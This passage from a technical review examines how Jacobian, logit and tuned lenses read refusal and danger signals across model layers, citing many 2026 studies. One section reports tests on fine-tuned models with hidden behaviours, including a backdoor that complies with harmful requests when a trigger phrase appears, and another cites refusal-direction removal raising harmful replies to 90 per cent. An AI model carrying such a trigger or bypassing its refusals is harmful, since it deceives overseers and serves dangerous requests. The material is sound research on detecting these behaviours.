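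Yan and colleagues instead add the curvature error to the squared size of the matrix $W^* - J$, leaving out the covariance and the constant. This adds an error in the output to an error in a slope, so the result depends on the units. If every activation were ten times as large and the later layers were rescaled to compensate, the readings and their errors would stay the same, but the squared slope difference would shrink a hundredfold. The covariance in the exact formula cancels that effect. The two sums agree only when $S$ is the identity matrix and the missing constant is zero.

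In Qwen3-8B, they report that both error terms shrink as the source layer approaches the output, and that measurements of the overall error support the theory. The trend is plausible because fewer layers remain to make the mapping nonlinear. But it is weak evidence that the overall error is the sum of those two terms, since almost any measure of approximation error would shrink in the same way. A large squared error also needn't produce a wrong word list, because the final normalisation removes any error that only rescales the vector.

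The missing constant cancels when a researcher compares two activations from the same layer, since $Jh_1 - Jh_2 = J(h_1 - h_2)$. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) decodes such differences, using pairs of prompts that differ only in one source of uncertainty. For prompts with missing information, the lens promotes "cannot" and "unable". Both words also appear in refusals, so a J-lens reading of "cannot" doesn't by itself show whether the model is refusing or lacks information.

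### A refusal that depends on a threshold

Refusal is conditional, and a single average slope represents a conditional rule badly. For an invented illustration, let $h$ again be the strength of a harm signal, and let the later layers add

$$f(h) = 5\max(0,\,h-2)$$

to the logit of "Sorry". They add nothing while $h$ is at most 2, and 5 for each unit above that. Suppose $h$ exceeds 2 in 2 per cent of the calibration text. The slope is 5 in those places and 0 everywhere else, so the average slope is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1.

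On a harmful request with $h = 3$, the later layers add 5 × (3 − 2) = 5 to the logit, but the averaged lens gives 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Using the Jacobian of this particular prompt wouldn't help, because multiplying its slope of 5 by the whole activation gives 15, which wrongly includes an effect from the first two units of $h$. The local Jacobian is suited only to predicting the effect of small changes, such as lowering $h$ from 3 to 2.9, which does lower the logit by 0.5.

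An error of this size changes the ranking of words. Suppose another part of the activation adds 1.5 to the logit of "Sure" on every kind of text, and the lens captures this effect correctly. The true refusal score is 5 − 1.5 = +3.5, but the lens gives 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2. Every other token whose score lies between 0.3 and 5 also moves ahead of "Sorry". Final normalisation can't fix this, because it rescales the whole vector, while the error affects one component far more than the others. Someone reading the list would conclude that the model hadn't yet computed a refusal at this layer, although the layer's contents are already enough to produce one.

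The usual calibration texts make the problem worse. Gurnee and colleagues used text resembling pretraining data, and most of the later work fits its lenses on Wikipedia articles, which are unlikely to contain chat models declining requests. Adding refused requests would raise the average slope, with the following effect on the illustration:

| Share of calibration text with $h$ above 2 | Average slope | Reading at $h = 1$ (true value 0) | Reading at $h = 3$ (true value 5) |
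|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 15 |

At 33 per cent, the lens gives the correct reading for the harmful request, but it now shows some inclination to refuse a mild one when the model has none. No share gets both right, because multiplying by a matrix can't reproduce the rule's threshold. A refusal-rich calibration set might still be useful for comparing requests. At 50 per cent, the readings at $h = 3$ and $h = 1$ are each 2.5 too high, so their difference of 5 is correct.

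### What survives the average

Effects can disappear from an average because they are rare, as in the illustration, or because they point in opposite directions in different contexts. Ostrow and colleagues separate these cases with an identity. For an activation direction $v$ of length one, the size of the lens's response is

$$\|Jv\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The first factor, $a$, is the average size of the effect of a small push along $v$ on the final vectors. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau$ measures how closely the effects at successive later tokens agree in direction, and $\rho_c$ measures how closely they agree across contexts.

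The threshold refusal scores low on $a$ because the push has no effect in 98 per cent of texts. It scores 1 on $\rho_c$ because any effect it does have raises "Sorry". A different refusal rule would score low on $\rho_c$ instead. If the harm signal raises "Sorry" by 5 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 4 in the other half, the average effect has size 4.5 but the averaged lens retains only 0.5. The signal might lower "Sorry" in contexts where the user has asked for a translation or a summary.

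The factor $\rho_\tau$ may also matter. Averaging over later tokens preserves signals that change slowly, such as the topic of a document, and weakens signals that change from word to word. A refusal needs its opening "Sorry" at only one position, while the danger of the request stays relevant for the whole reply. Averaging would therefore favour danger words over refusal words in J-lens readouts. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that weight the later tokens to pick out faster signals, but they tested it only on a toy task.

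They tested the identity's predictions on small two-layer transformers trained on sequences generated by three hidden variables. When the variables differed in how long they persisted, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every training run. The results for context dependence were noisier. The transformers treated the most context-dependent variable more consistently than the theory predicted, so averaging may lose less in real models than theoretical calculations suggest.

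Averaging still loses a considerable amount in large models. An average of matrices needn't resemble any of them. For example, rotating a vector 90 degrees to the left or to the right preserves its length, but the average of the two rotations maps every vector to zero. Ostrow and colleagues compared individual and averaged Jacobians from the halfway layer of four open models. They found that the average's singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, did not match those of the individual Jacobians.

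Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, measured how much cancels in averaging. On a scale where the identity matrix scores 1, the averaged Jacobian over 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B scores 0.46, and the lens's top word matches the model's final output only 2 per cent of the time. They still recovered the concept "Italy" over the same 39 layers, from a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". They attribute this to a small number of directions on which different prompts agree, which survive while the rest cancel. They therefore judge a lens by whether it finds a specific concept and whether altering that concept's direction changes the output, not by its overall agreement with the model. If they are right, a lens can work well for countries and fail for refusals in the same model and layer, so success on one kind of word is poor evidence about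 another.

Yan and colleagues looked at where the surviving signal comes from. They define the Jacobian energy of a pair of positions as the squared norm of the Jacobian between them. This energy is high when a small change at the source position strongly affects the final vector at the target position.

In Qwen3-8B, total energy falls with depth, and a small fraction of position pairs holds most of it. Some of these strong pairs link a position to itself or to a near neighbour, which mostly serves next-token prediction. The others involve a few special positions that influence many later positions or receive information from many earlier ones.

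If most pairs contribute little but noise, leaving them out should improve the lens. A test of this refitted the lens on 200 texts using only the highest-energy pairs, then ran it on the six kinds of task from the original lens comparison. The score counts the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept appears among the top ten words. It rose from 18.71 with all pairs to 22.14 with the top 20 per cent and 22.00 with the top 10 per cent, but fell to 16.45 with the top 1 per cent. Most of the gain came from tasks such as multilingual prompts and order of operations, while scores on multi-hop questions fell slightly.

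This score rises when a lens shows the concept in more places, including any places where the model hasn't computed it yet. A higher score therefore doesn't guarantee that the lens correctly identifies the layer where the concept is first computed. Dropping every pair that links a position to itself was meant to separate next-token prediction from concept reading, but it weakened both abilities, which suggests that they use the same directions.

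Filtering would help in the threshold illustration because the active 2 per cent of places would all fall within the top 10 per cent. The average slope would rise to 1, and the reading at $h = 3$ would rise to 3. But in a real model, energy adds up effects on every coordinate of the final vector, so the contexts that matter for "Sorry" needn't have high energy.

Anthropic asked an outside researcher to publicly assess the original paper. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026) is enthusiastic about the findings but calls the lens a "useful (but limited) tool", mainly for suggesting hypotheses about unusual behaviour. The reviewer considers an average Jacobian over pretraining text a crude way to find a concept's direction, and expects it to miss some concepts and falsely report others. These errors should matter more for interventions than for reading concepts from the model,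 because removing a slightly wrong direction removes only part of the concept, and pushing harder to compensate also amplifies the error.

The review also argues that a concept that many circuits write and many others read should tend to occupy one consistent direction, because that lets all of them use it. When only one circuit writes a concept and only one other reads it, this consistency isn't needed, and the concept may lie along a direction that the lens doesn't associate with any word. We don't know which case describes a model's internal signal to refuse. If only one circuit writes the signal and one other reads it, the lens could miss it entirely and still work well on countries and planets.

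### Early layers: empty or unreadable

The J-lens readouts in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are noisy either because those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or because they contain such content but the lens can't show it. The error analysis makes the second explanation plausible, since early layers have the most computation ahead of them, but it can't rule out the first.

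Even when the averaged Jacobian reduces an activation to almost nothing, final normalisation scales the remainder back to full size, so the lens still prints a ranked list, however noisy. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the correct answer ranked 11,184th at the first layer tested and was still only 405th at the ninth. It also found that a constant which the final step adds for every input correlates at 0.66 with how common each token is, which gives frequent words an advantage regardless of what the activation contains.

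Wang and Reid describe a lens that missed content in Ouro-2.6B, a model that passes its text through the same 48 layers four times. A J-lens aimed at the end of all four passes showed only punctuation during the first three. When they fitted a separate lens aimed at the end of each pass, meaningful concepts appeared from the second pass onward. The architecture is unusual, but the case shows that a lens can miss a layer's content when its target is too far away.

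*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) addresses the same problem in ordinary models. The R-lens differs from the J-lens only in how it computes the derivatives. It uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing credit for a network's output among its inputs. Under these rules, backpropagation treats certain quantities as constants.

One rule applies to SiLU, a function inside many MLPs that multiplies its input $z$ by a factor $\sigma(z)$ between 0 and 1. At $z = 1$ the output is 0.73 but the slope is 0.93, so slope times input is too large. The R-lens holds the factor fixed at 0.73, so that multiplying it by the input gives the correct output. Another rule applies to gates, which multiply two signals together. If both signals are proportional to $h$, their product grows with $h^2$ and slope times $h$ is twice the product, so the rule halves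 each branch's share. A third rule holds the denominator of the normalisation step fixed. All three make the matrix better suited to multiplying a whole activation, which is how every lens uses it. They don't change the result for the threshold refusal, because that function's slope is 5 or 0 with or without the rules and the average remains 0.1.

The R-lens and J-lens give very different results in early layers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens shows it at layer 14. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranks "against" first at layer 4, and the J-lens never shows it at that position. The R-lens's advantage was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, and absent for the smallest models tested.

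The paper also reports removing the direction of the intermediate word from activations on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all models, accuracy fell much further with the R-lens direction removed than with the J-lens or logit-lens direction removed, so the R-lens does more than produce tidier word lists. To estimate roughly how early a concept is present, the paper uses linear probes trained to tell ten related concepts apart. The R-lens came closer than the J-lens to the layer where the probes became almost perfect, and for landmarks it beat the probes.

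The post concludes that early layers are clearly not empty, and its evidence supports this for facts closely tied to the current word. But "Japan" at layer 2 could be an association that the model stores with "sushi" and retrieves in any context, which is very different from assessing a request. The last prompt token is a harder case because attention must first carry any sign of danger there. None of the post's five kinds of test includes refusals, so an early layer that shows no refusal words at that token could still be either empty or unreadable.

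### Changing the average, or giving it up

The J++-lens, by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey (2026), combines relevance rules with a more selective average. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each, and takes a weighted sum of the eight averages, with negative weights allowed. It fits the weights so that the lens reveals the hidden step in labelled puzzles, such as "heart" in a question about how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has.

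A separate matrix for each cluster could capture a conditional refusal if one cluster held the harmful requests and the lens used that cluster's matrix only for them. The J++-lens uses the clusters only during fitting, then merges everything into one matrix. In the threshold illustration, giving the active cluster a weight of one third would produce the correct 5 at $h = 3$ but also 1.67 at $h = 1$. Unlike the plain average, the J++-lens can give a rare cluster more influence than its 2 per cent share. However, that weight comes from puzzles about organs, which provide no information about which cluster matters for refusal.

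Petrowitsch and colleagues tested both lenses on fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B with hidden behaviours. One version complied with harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. They decoded both the change in weights between the original and fine-tuned models and the change in activations on ordinary text.

For weight changes, the J++-lens ranked words naming the hidden behaviour higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings. The plain J-lens usually helped within single layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words at many layers, which spoiled its combined ranking. For activation changes in the harmful-compliance model, both lenses ranked refusal words lower than the logit lens did. The highest-ranked refusal word was 1,540th with the logit lens, 4,389th with the J-lens and 3,731st with the J++-lens. This may be due more to the test than to the lenses, because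 the text contained neither the trigger nor, presumably, anything to refuse.

The weight readings also need careful interpretation, because refusal words appeared in those of a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. In one of the two training setups, they ranked as high as in the model with the hidden behaviour. The readout detected that training had changed something about refusal, but it could not show that a trigger would switch refusal off.

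Neither repair settles how to treat attention. The R-lens lets the attention pattern move, as the default J-lens does, but for large changes a moving pattern and a frozen one can both give badly wrong estimates. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and puts 99 per cent on "bomb". The slope of that weight with respect to the head's score for "bomb" is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If the score fell by 4.6, the weight would drop by 0.49, to an even split, but the estimate from the slope is a drop of only about 0.05. With a frozen pattern, the estimate is no drop at all. Gurnee and colleagues found that freezing made little difference on average, but it could still matter on a prompt where the reply depends on which token one head attends to.

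An alternative to averaging is to describe a single prompt exactly. In a comment on the review, James Golden points out that, for a given input, the Jacobian perfectly reproduces the output of a network built only from ReLU functions, which set negative numbers to zero, and linear layers that add no constants. He extends the idea to language models such as Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 12B by detaching the nonlinear parts from the gradient, which treats them as constants fixed at their values for that prompt. The resulting detached Jacobian has one matrix per input token, and together the matrices reproduce the output exactly.

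The threshold refusal illustrates this if a second coordinate $u$, always equal to 1, supplies the threshold, so that $f = 5\max(0,\,h - 2u)$. At $h = 3$ the slopes are 5 for $h$ and −10 for $u$. Multiplying them by the activation gives 5 × 3 − 10 × 1 = 5, which is the true value, whereas the earlier attempts gave 0.3 and 15. At $h = 1$ both slopes are 0, so the result is 0, which is also correct.

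The matrix changes with each input, so researchers have no fixed direction for "Sorry" to look for across requests. An exact account of one reply also poorly predicts what a different activation would have produced. For example, applying the slopes from $h = 3$ at $h = 1$ gives 5 × 1 − 10 × 1 = −5, although the later layers would add 0. To find the effect of a change that large, a researcher has to run the model again.

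## Refusal words seen through the logit lens and tuned lens

Several research groups have followed refusal words through a model's layers with the logit lens or the tuned lens. The traces often point to a narrow band of layers, or even a single one. What those layers mean depends heavily on the readout position and on the words the researchers tracked.

### "Sorry" and "cannot" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct

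In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) try to prevent refusal rates from falling when users sample replies at high temperature, which makes word choice more random. In an appendix, they apply the logit lens to the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 17 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set that the model refuses with a stock opening. The model writes each reply greedily, always picking the top-ranked token, and they then use the lens to find the rank of the words it wrote.

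All 17 replies begin "I'm sorry, but I" and continue with "cannot", "can't" or "don't". The tracked tokens are "sorry", the third in the reply, and the start of the decline ("cannot", "can" or "don"), the seventh. At layer 18, neither token ranks first in any reply. "Sorry" first reaches the top rank at layer 22, in 14 of the 17 replies, and by layer 23 it has done so in all 17. The seventh token rises more gradually. It ranks first in 10 replies at layer 22 and in 15 at the last layer, and in nine of the ten replies plotted in the appendix, it first reaches the top rank between layers 19 and 27.

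(The figure of 15 is odd. At the last layer the logit lens gives the model's own output, so a greedily chosen token should always rank first. A repetition penalty or a small numerical difference between two runs could explain the two exceptions.)

Howard and colleagues warn that the trace "does not identify a causal refusal decision point", and the seventh token, "cannot", shows why. When the model predicts it, the text already reads "I'm sorry, but I", and almost anyone would say the refusal is decided. Yet "cannot" doesn't rank first until layer 19 or later. At this position, then, that layer marks where the next word becomes readable in a reply that is already a refusal. "Sorry" is a less extreme case because "I'm" could still continue as "I'm happy to help", but its reading also comes from inside the reply, two tokens after the end of the prompt.

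The appearance of "sorry" at layer 22 may also reflect a limit of the logit lens more than the timing of refusal. In the *JLence* test on Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens first showed "Paris" at about the same layer, many layers later than the Jacobian lens did. If the logit lens can't read most words in this model before about layer 22, "sorry" would first appear there even if an earlier layer had determined the refusal. Tracing ordinary words such as "Here" or "Sure" in compliant replies would test this. If they also rose to the top rank at layers 22 and 23, the timing would not be specific to refusal.

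### A reasoning model that opens with "Okay" either way

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, sample many replies from reasoning models to harmful requests and separate those in which the model eventually refuses from those in which it gives harmful instructions. They then use the logit lens at the start of the reply to compare the ranks of "I" and "Sorry" with those of "Okay" and "Alright".

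In the deep layers, "Okay" and "Alright" rise towards first place in both groups, while the refusal openers fall. At layer 30 of the 32-layer DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, "okay" and "Okay" each have a probability of 31 per cent. At layer 32, "Okay" has 55 per cent, "Alright" has 45 per cent, and "I" rounds to zero.

The readout fails to separate the groups because at the last layer it has to reproduce the model's next token. Nearly all of these replies begin with "Okay" or "Alright", including the ones that end in refusal. Models of this kind think about the request before refusing, so "Sorry" is an unlikely first word and the refusal score is strongly negative for both outcomes.

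The vectors at the last prompt token depend only on the prompt. If the model refuses a request in one sample and gives harmful instructions in another, each layer's vector at that token is the same in both samples, so no lens or probe applied there could tell which reply will follow. At most, a lens or probe could estimate how often the model will refuse that request.

Yang and colleagues interpret the trace as later layers "overriding safety representations", but the ranks alone don't establish this. "Sorry" drops in rank whenever other words gain more, which can happen without any layer removing a signal about harm. Another of their measurements suggests that "Okay" has little to do with the danger of the request. They used integrated gradients, which divides the credit for an output among the input tokens, to explain the margin of "Okay" over "Sorry". The strongest instruction or formatting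 token, such as "Write" or a line break, received on average 3.28 times the credit of the strongest harmful token when the model went on to refuse, and 3.50 times when it didn't.

The outcome is also still open at this point. Forcing the first token to be "Safety" cut the share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply from 37 to 4 per cent in the Llama-based model. Anyone who took "Okay" at 55 per cent in the last layer to mean that the model would comply would often be wrong.

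Refusal words do become readable in reasoning models at a later position, where the model has to write one. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) use the logit lens to score each vector by comparing a set of refusal words with a set of compliance words. They then measure how much more the MLPs raise this score on harmful requests than on harmless ones. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, this difference is small a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the chain of thought, but jumps to a median of 16.8 at the position that predicts the first word of the visible answer. By then the model may already have written in its chain of thought that it will decline, so this result is similar to finding "cannot" after "I'm sorry, but I".

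### Tuned lenses on hazardous-knowledge questions

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* examines why models that often refuse a hazardous question in open-ended form almost never refuse it when they have to pick A, B, C or D. The questions come from WMDP, a common test of hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The paper compares the two formats in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using a tuned lens at the last prompt token.

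The paper samples ten open-ended replies per question from Llama and eight from Qwen to find out which questions each model tends to refuse. For Llama, a question counts as "majority-refused" if at least six of the ten replies are refusals. The tracked refusal word is "I" for Llama, and "I" or "As" for Qwen, which sometimes begins with "As a language model".

| | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Qwen3-8B (36 layers) |
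|---|---|---|
| Refusal word builds up, open-ended format | Layers 11–25 | Layers 16–35 |
| Correct letter takes over, multiple-choice format | Layers 15–18 | Layers 22–25 |

In the open-ended format, the probability of the refusal word rises gradually across layers, and much further for questions the model refused most of the time than for those it never refused. In the multiple-choice format, it stays near zero at every layer. The probability curves for the answer letters look the same whether or not the model refuses the open-ended version. The paper concludes that the model commits to a letter quickly, which prevents the slower refusal process from forming.

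Some of this may come from the lens itself. A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, and the paper trains a separate one for each format. When a layer has incomplete information about that output, the best possible prediction gives each word its mean final probability over all the prompts that look alike at that layer. About 12 per cent of Llama's open-ended replies begin with "I", so an ideal lens at a layer with no useful information would give "I" a probability of about 12 per cent on every open-ended question. As later layers contain more information, that probability would rise for questions the model tends to refuse and fall for the others.

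That produces the gradual build-up and widening gap that the paper reports, whether or not the model itself computes the refusal gradually. The lens could be picking up the topic of the question long before any layer turns it into a refusal. In the invented model from the opening section, for example, a tuned lens could rank "Sorry" above "Sure" after layer 12, although the wording changes only at layer 25. The refusal word starts to rise at layers 11 and 16 in the two models, the same layers where the paper finds its refusal direction to be strongest, which fits this reading.

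The flat line in the multiple-choice format is weaker evidence still. That lens was trained on prompts whose replies almost always begin with an answer letter, so training favoured a near-zero probability for "I" at every layer, and the offset $b_\ell$ could produce this without using the activation. If a refusal signal formed in the middle layers and a later layer cancelled it, this lens would probably miss it. The curves for the two formats also come from different lenses. They would be easier to compare if both came from one lens trained on both formats, or from a plain logit lens.

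Some of the paper's evidence doesn't depend on either lens. In Llama at layer 11, the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction is about 0.11 to 0.12 for majority-refused questions in open-ended form and about 0.036 for the same questions in multiple-choice form. Harmless questions score about 0.03. This supports the claim that something upstream of the wording differs between formats. In Qwen3-8B both values are close to zero and the samples are small, and the paper treats that result as only suggestive. Another test traced the effect to the instruction to reply with a single letter. Without that instruction, Llama gave "I" a probability of about 0.5 on majority-refused questions, even with the four options in the prompt. With the instruction, the probability fell to about 0.05.

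### Layer 20 in gpt-oss-20b

COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) summarises a study of gpt-oss-20b, a 24-layer mixture-of-experts model. In this design, each MLP is split into many smaller networks, and only a few of them run for each token. Probes distinguish harmful from harmless content with 91 per cent accuracy by layer 7, but COAI Research reports that the refusal decision "consolidates" only around layer 20. It calls the 13 layers in between the "knowing-acting gap".

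The first number is a probe's accuracy at detecting harm. The summary doesn't define the measurement behind the second, which could be the rank of refusal words in a logit lens, a probe that predicts the reply, or the effect of steering. COAI Research also report that the final layer reverses much of the accumulated safety signal. That sounds more like a projection onto a refusal direction than a word ranking, but this is a guess.

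Layer 20 of 24 in gpt-oss-20b is at 83 per cent of depth, and layer 22 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is at 79 per cent. We can't tell whether these layers mark the same event without knowing what the layer 20 figure measures. gpt-oss-20b is also a reasoning model, so if the figure did come from refusal words at the end of the prompt, it would have the same problem as the "Okay" replies.

### Which words count as refusal

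Since "I" can open a refusal or a helpful reply, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* checks how well it separates the two on the open-ended WMDP replies:

| Model | Refusals that open with the tracked word | Other replies that do |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B ("I") | 99.5% of 3,713 | 1.7% of 32,967 |
| Qwen3-8B ("I" or "As") | 94.4% of 375 | 0.8% of 28,969 |

These words are less reliable markers of refusal than they appear, because refusals are rare in this data and even a small share of the other replies is a sizeable number by comparison. About 87 per cent of Llama's replies that open with "I" are refusals, but only about 60 per cent of Qwen's replies that open with "I" or "As" are. The check is also partly circular, because the paper identifies refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which favours refusals that begin with "I". And WMDP asks factual questions, to which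 Llama's compliant replies mostly begin with "The" or "To". Requests for help with a task would probably draw more compliant replies that begin with "I", such as "I'd be happy to".

A longer phrase removes some of the ambiguity. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scores Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by the probability that its reply begins with "I can't". About 88 per cent of the refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 replies begin this way, but the score reaches a ROC-AUC of only 0.764 on a balanced sample. The phrase is three tokens long, so a lens applied at a single position can't decode all of it.

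Refusals also vary by kind. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies how Qwen3-1.7B declines questions it can't answer. The model nearly always begins these replies "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when the paper passes a probe's refusal direction through the unembedding matrix, the ten highest-scoring tokens are all forms of "as". A trace of "Sorry" would have missed these refusals. Some safety refusals have no stock opening at all. Across seven models, Howard and colleagues found that 715 of 8,512 greedy refusals, or 8 per cent, were missed by a list of known openings in at least one run, even though the list included openings learned separately for each model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the share was 20 per cent. Most of these replies began by deflecting ("I understand you're looking for…") or by objecting that the request was illegal or wrong. The 17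 replies in the logit-lens trace all had a standard opening, so the trace doesn't cover such refusals.

A model can change its wording and still refuse. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that an ablation at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B-IT turned "I cannot provide instructions" into warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". A refusal score based on "I" would presumably fall, even though the model still didn't help.

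### Letting the model's replies choose the words

Weng and colleagues test whether their results depend on a hand-chosen word list. If $z_v(h)$ is the logit that the logit lens gives to token $v$, their score for a vector $h$ is

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r\in\mathcal R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in\mathcal C} e^{z_c(h)},$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of refusal tokens and $\mathcal C$ the set of compliance tokens. Because of the exponentials, the score mostly follows the highest-scoring token in each set.

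To build new sets, they collect 292 replies from each of three models, on prompts that don't appear in the later tests. They sort the replies into refused and complied, and note which tokens occur among the first eight of each reply. Suppose a token appears in $n_R$ of $N_R$ refusals and in $n_C$ of $N_C$ compliant replies. Its score is

$$s = \log\frac{n_R+0.5}{N_R-n_R+0.5} - \log\frac{n_C+0.5}{N_C-n_C+0.5}.$$

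The added halves keep the score finite when a count is zero. For Llama there were 81 refusals and 208 compliant replies. In an invented example, "I" appears in 78 of the refusals and 30 of the compliant replies and scores 4.88, while "request" appears in only 20 refusals but no compliant replies and scores 4.93, so it ranks higher. Words that appear only in refusals can therefore rank highly even if most refusals don't contain them. A token must also appear at least five times, and its score must have the same sign in at least 95 per cent of 2,000 random resamplings of the data. The top three or top eight tokens for refusal and for compliance then form the sets.

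| Model | Top three refusal tokens | Next five | Top three compliance tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | "'t", "I", "can" | "request", "assist", "fulfill", "Is", "help" | "of", "The", "Here" |
| Qwen3-8B | "I", "cannot", "instructions" | "request", "'m", "provide", "unable", "illegal" | "Here", "are", "the" |
| Qwen3-14B | "I", "or", "'m" | "unable", "any", "cannot", "assist", "instructions" | "of", "Here", "are" |

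Several of these tokens, such as "'t" and "of", are very unlikely to begin a reply. They come from the first eight tokens of replies, but the lens reads the position that predicts only the first token.

Most of the results hold when the word sets change. Weng and colleagues compare four readouts on three models: their original set, "I" alone on the refusal side, and the two calibrated sets. In eleven of the twelve combinations, the MLPs contribute more than attention to the difference in refusal score between harmful and harmless requests, and in eleven the largest single MLP contribution comes in the final layer. Their conclusion that the findings don't depend on "a particular refusal-opening token" is too strong, because every alternative set includes "I". The test shows that adding other words to "I" usually changes little, but not what would happen without "I".

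The exception to the first pattern is Qwen3-8B with eight calibrated tokens:

| Token set, Qwen3-8B | From attention | From MLPs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.94 | 16.73 | 14.79 |
| "I" | 0.47 | 15.39 | 15.86 |
| Calibrated, three tokens | −0.52 | 15.40 | 14.88 |
| Calibrated, eight tokens | 7.73 | 7.16 | 14.89 |

Each contribution is the score after a module minus the score before it, so the contributions add up to the final score minus the starting score. The readout token is the same in every prompt and starts from the same vector, so harmful and harmless requests start with the same score. Each sum in the last column is therefore the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the model's output. The sums are almost equal, so this difference hardly depends on the choice of words. The choice does change attention's share of the difference, which is about half with eight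 tokens instead of almost none.

This is a problem for anyone using such a score to locate refusal. At the output, where we already know what the model will write, one or two plausible openers dominate each set, so adding "illegal" or "instructions" makes little difference. At intermediate layers, those words may rank highest in the set, and they could do so because the model represents the topic of a harmful request rather than an intention to decline. The choice of words therefore matters most in the layers that a lens is supposed to explain.

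The prompt format can also change the result. Across 18 chat models with their usual templates, the last quarter of the layers supplies a median of 64 per cent of the positive MLP contributions to the refusal score. Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement on six models with a plain-text prompt ending in "Assistant response:". With that prompt, the share was 23 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 15 per cent in Gemma-4-12B, and Llama's largest contribution came 58 per cent of the way through its layers.

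## Refusal and danger seen through the Jacobian lens

Most J-lens results on safety-relevant prompts concern words such as "dangerous" and "unsafe", and far fewer concern refusal words such as "Sorry" or "cannot". This difference matters because a model can represent danger and still answer.

### Danger words in the user's turn

In one example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a base model, trained only to predict text, with the post-trained model made from it, which has learned to act as an assistant. A user reports taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and adds that "all my pain is gone". The dose is a standard 1,000 mg in one version of the prompt and a dangerous 8,000 mg overdose in the other. Gurnee and colleagues apply the lens at the word "is", at 58 per cent of the model's depth, well before the user asks for anything.

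| | 1,000 mg | 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model | "safely", "safe", "maximum" | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" |
| Base model | "pain", "now", "feels" | "pain", "now", "feels" |

As with "bomb" and "pie", the difference in the first row must have come through attention, here to the dose. The base model's activations may also encode the dose, but the lens shows no assessment of it in them.

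To check whether this holds more widely, Gurnee and colleagues built a small suite of prompts in which a user innocently describes a hazardous situation. For each prompt, they fixed a short list of words indicating the expected reaction. At every token, they took the median rank of these words over the workspace layers. They then compared the best rank reached anywhere in the user's turn with the best reached during the reply. In the post-trained model, danger words already rank high during the user's turn. The base model writes similar replies, but its danger words tend to rank high only once the reply has begun.

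A median rank of 5 means that some reaction word was in the top five in about half of the workspace layers, but it doesn't show which layers those were.

It also doesn't measure refusal. Someone who has taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol needs urgent advice, and a good assistant gives it, so "dangerous" here precedes an answer rather than a refusal. The base model replies similarly, which suggests that such a reply doesn't require the early assessment. A companion suite of nine prompts shows the same problem with "sorry", a refusal word. In these prompts, a user mentions a bereavement while asking for practical help. The reaction words, including "sorry", rank at or near the top during the user's turn, and the model then writes "I'm sorry for your loss" and helps. Anyone tracing "sorry" through the layers to locate refusal would need prompts like these as a control.

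### Danger recognition and refusal rates in open models

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) move the readout to the last prompt token and test it on 313 forbidden requests and 320 harmless prompts chosen because they sound alarming. For each prompt, they take the top 100 J-lens words at each layer, count how many are on a fixed list of 170 safety words, and add up the counts over all layers. Their main score, SafetyAUC, is the ROC-AUC of this total for separating the two groups, where 0.5 is chance.

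| Model | SafetyAUC | Forbidden requests refused | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | 95.8% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 75.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 70.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 38.3% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 0.0% | 90.4% |

The first four models separate the two groups of prompts almost equally well, yet their refusal rates range from 0 to 96 per cent. The zero is partly an artefact, because the model with extra safety training starts by saying the request is illegal and then offers an alternative, which the phrase search doesn't count as a refusal. But the other three still differ by 25 percentage points. A readout can therefore distinguish forbidden requests very well without predicting much about how often the model will decline them.

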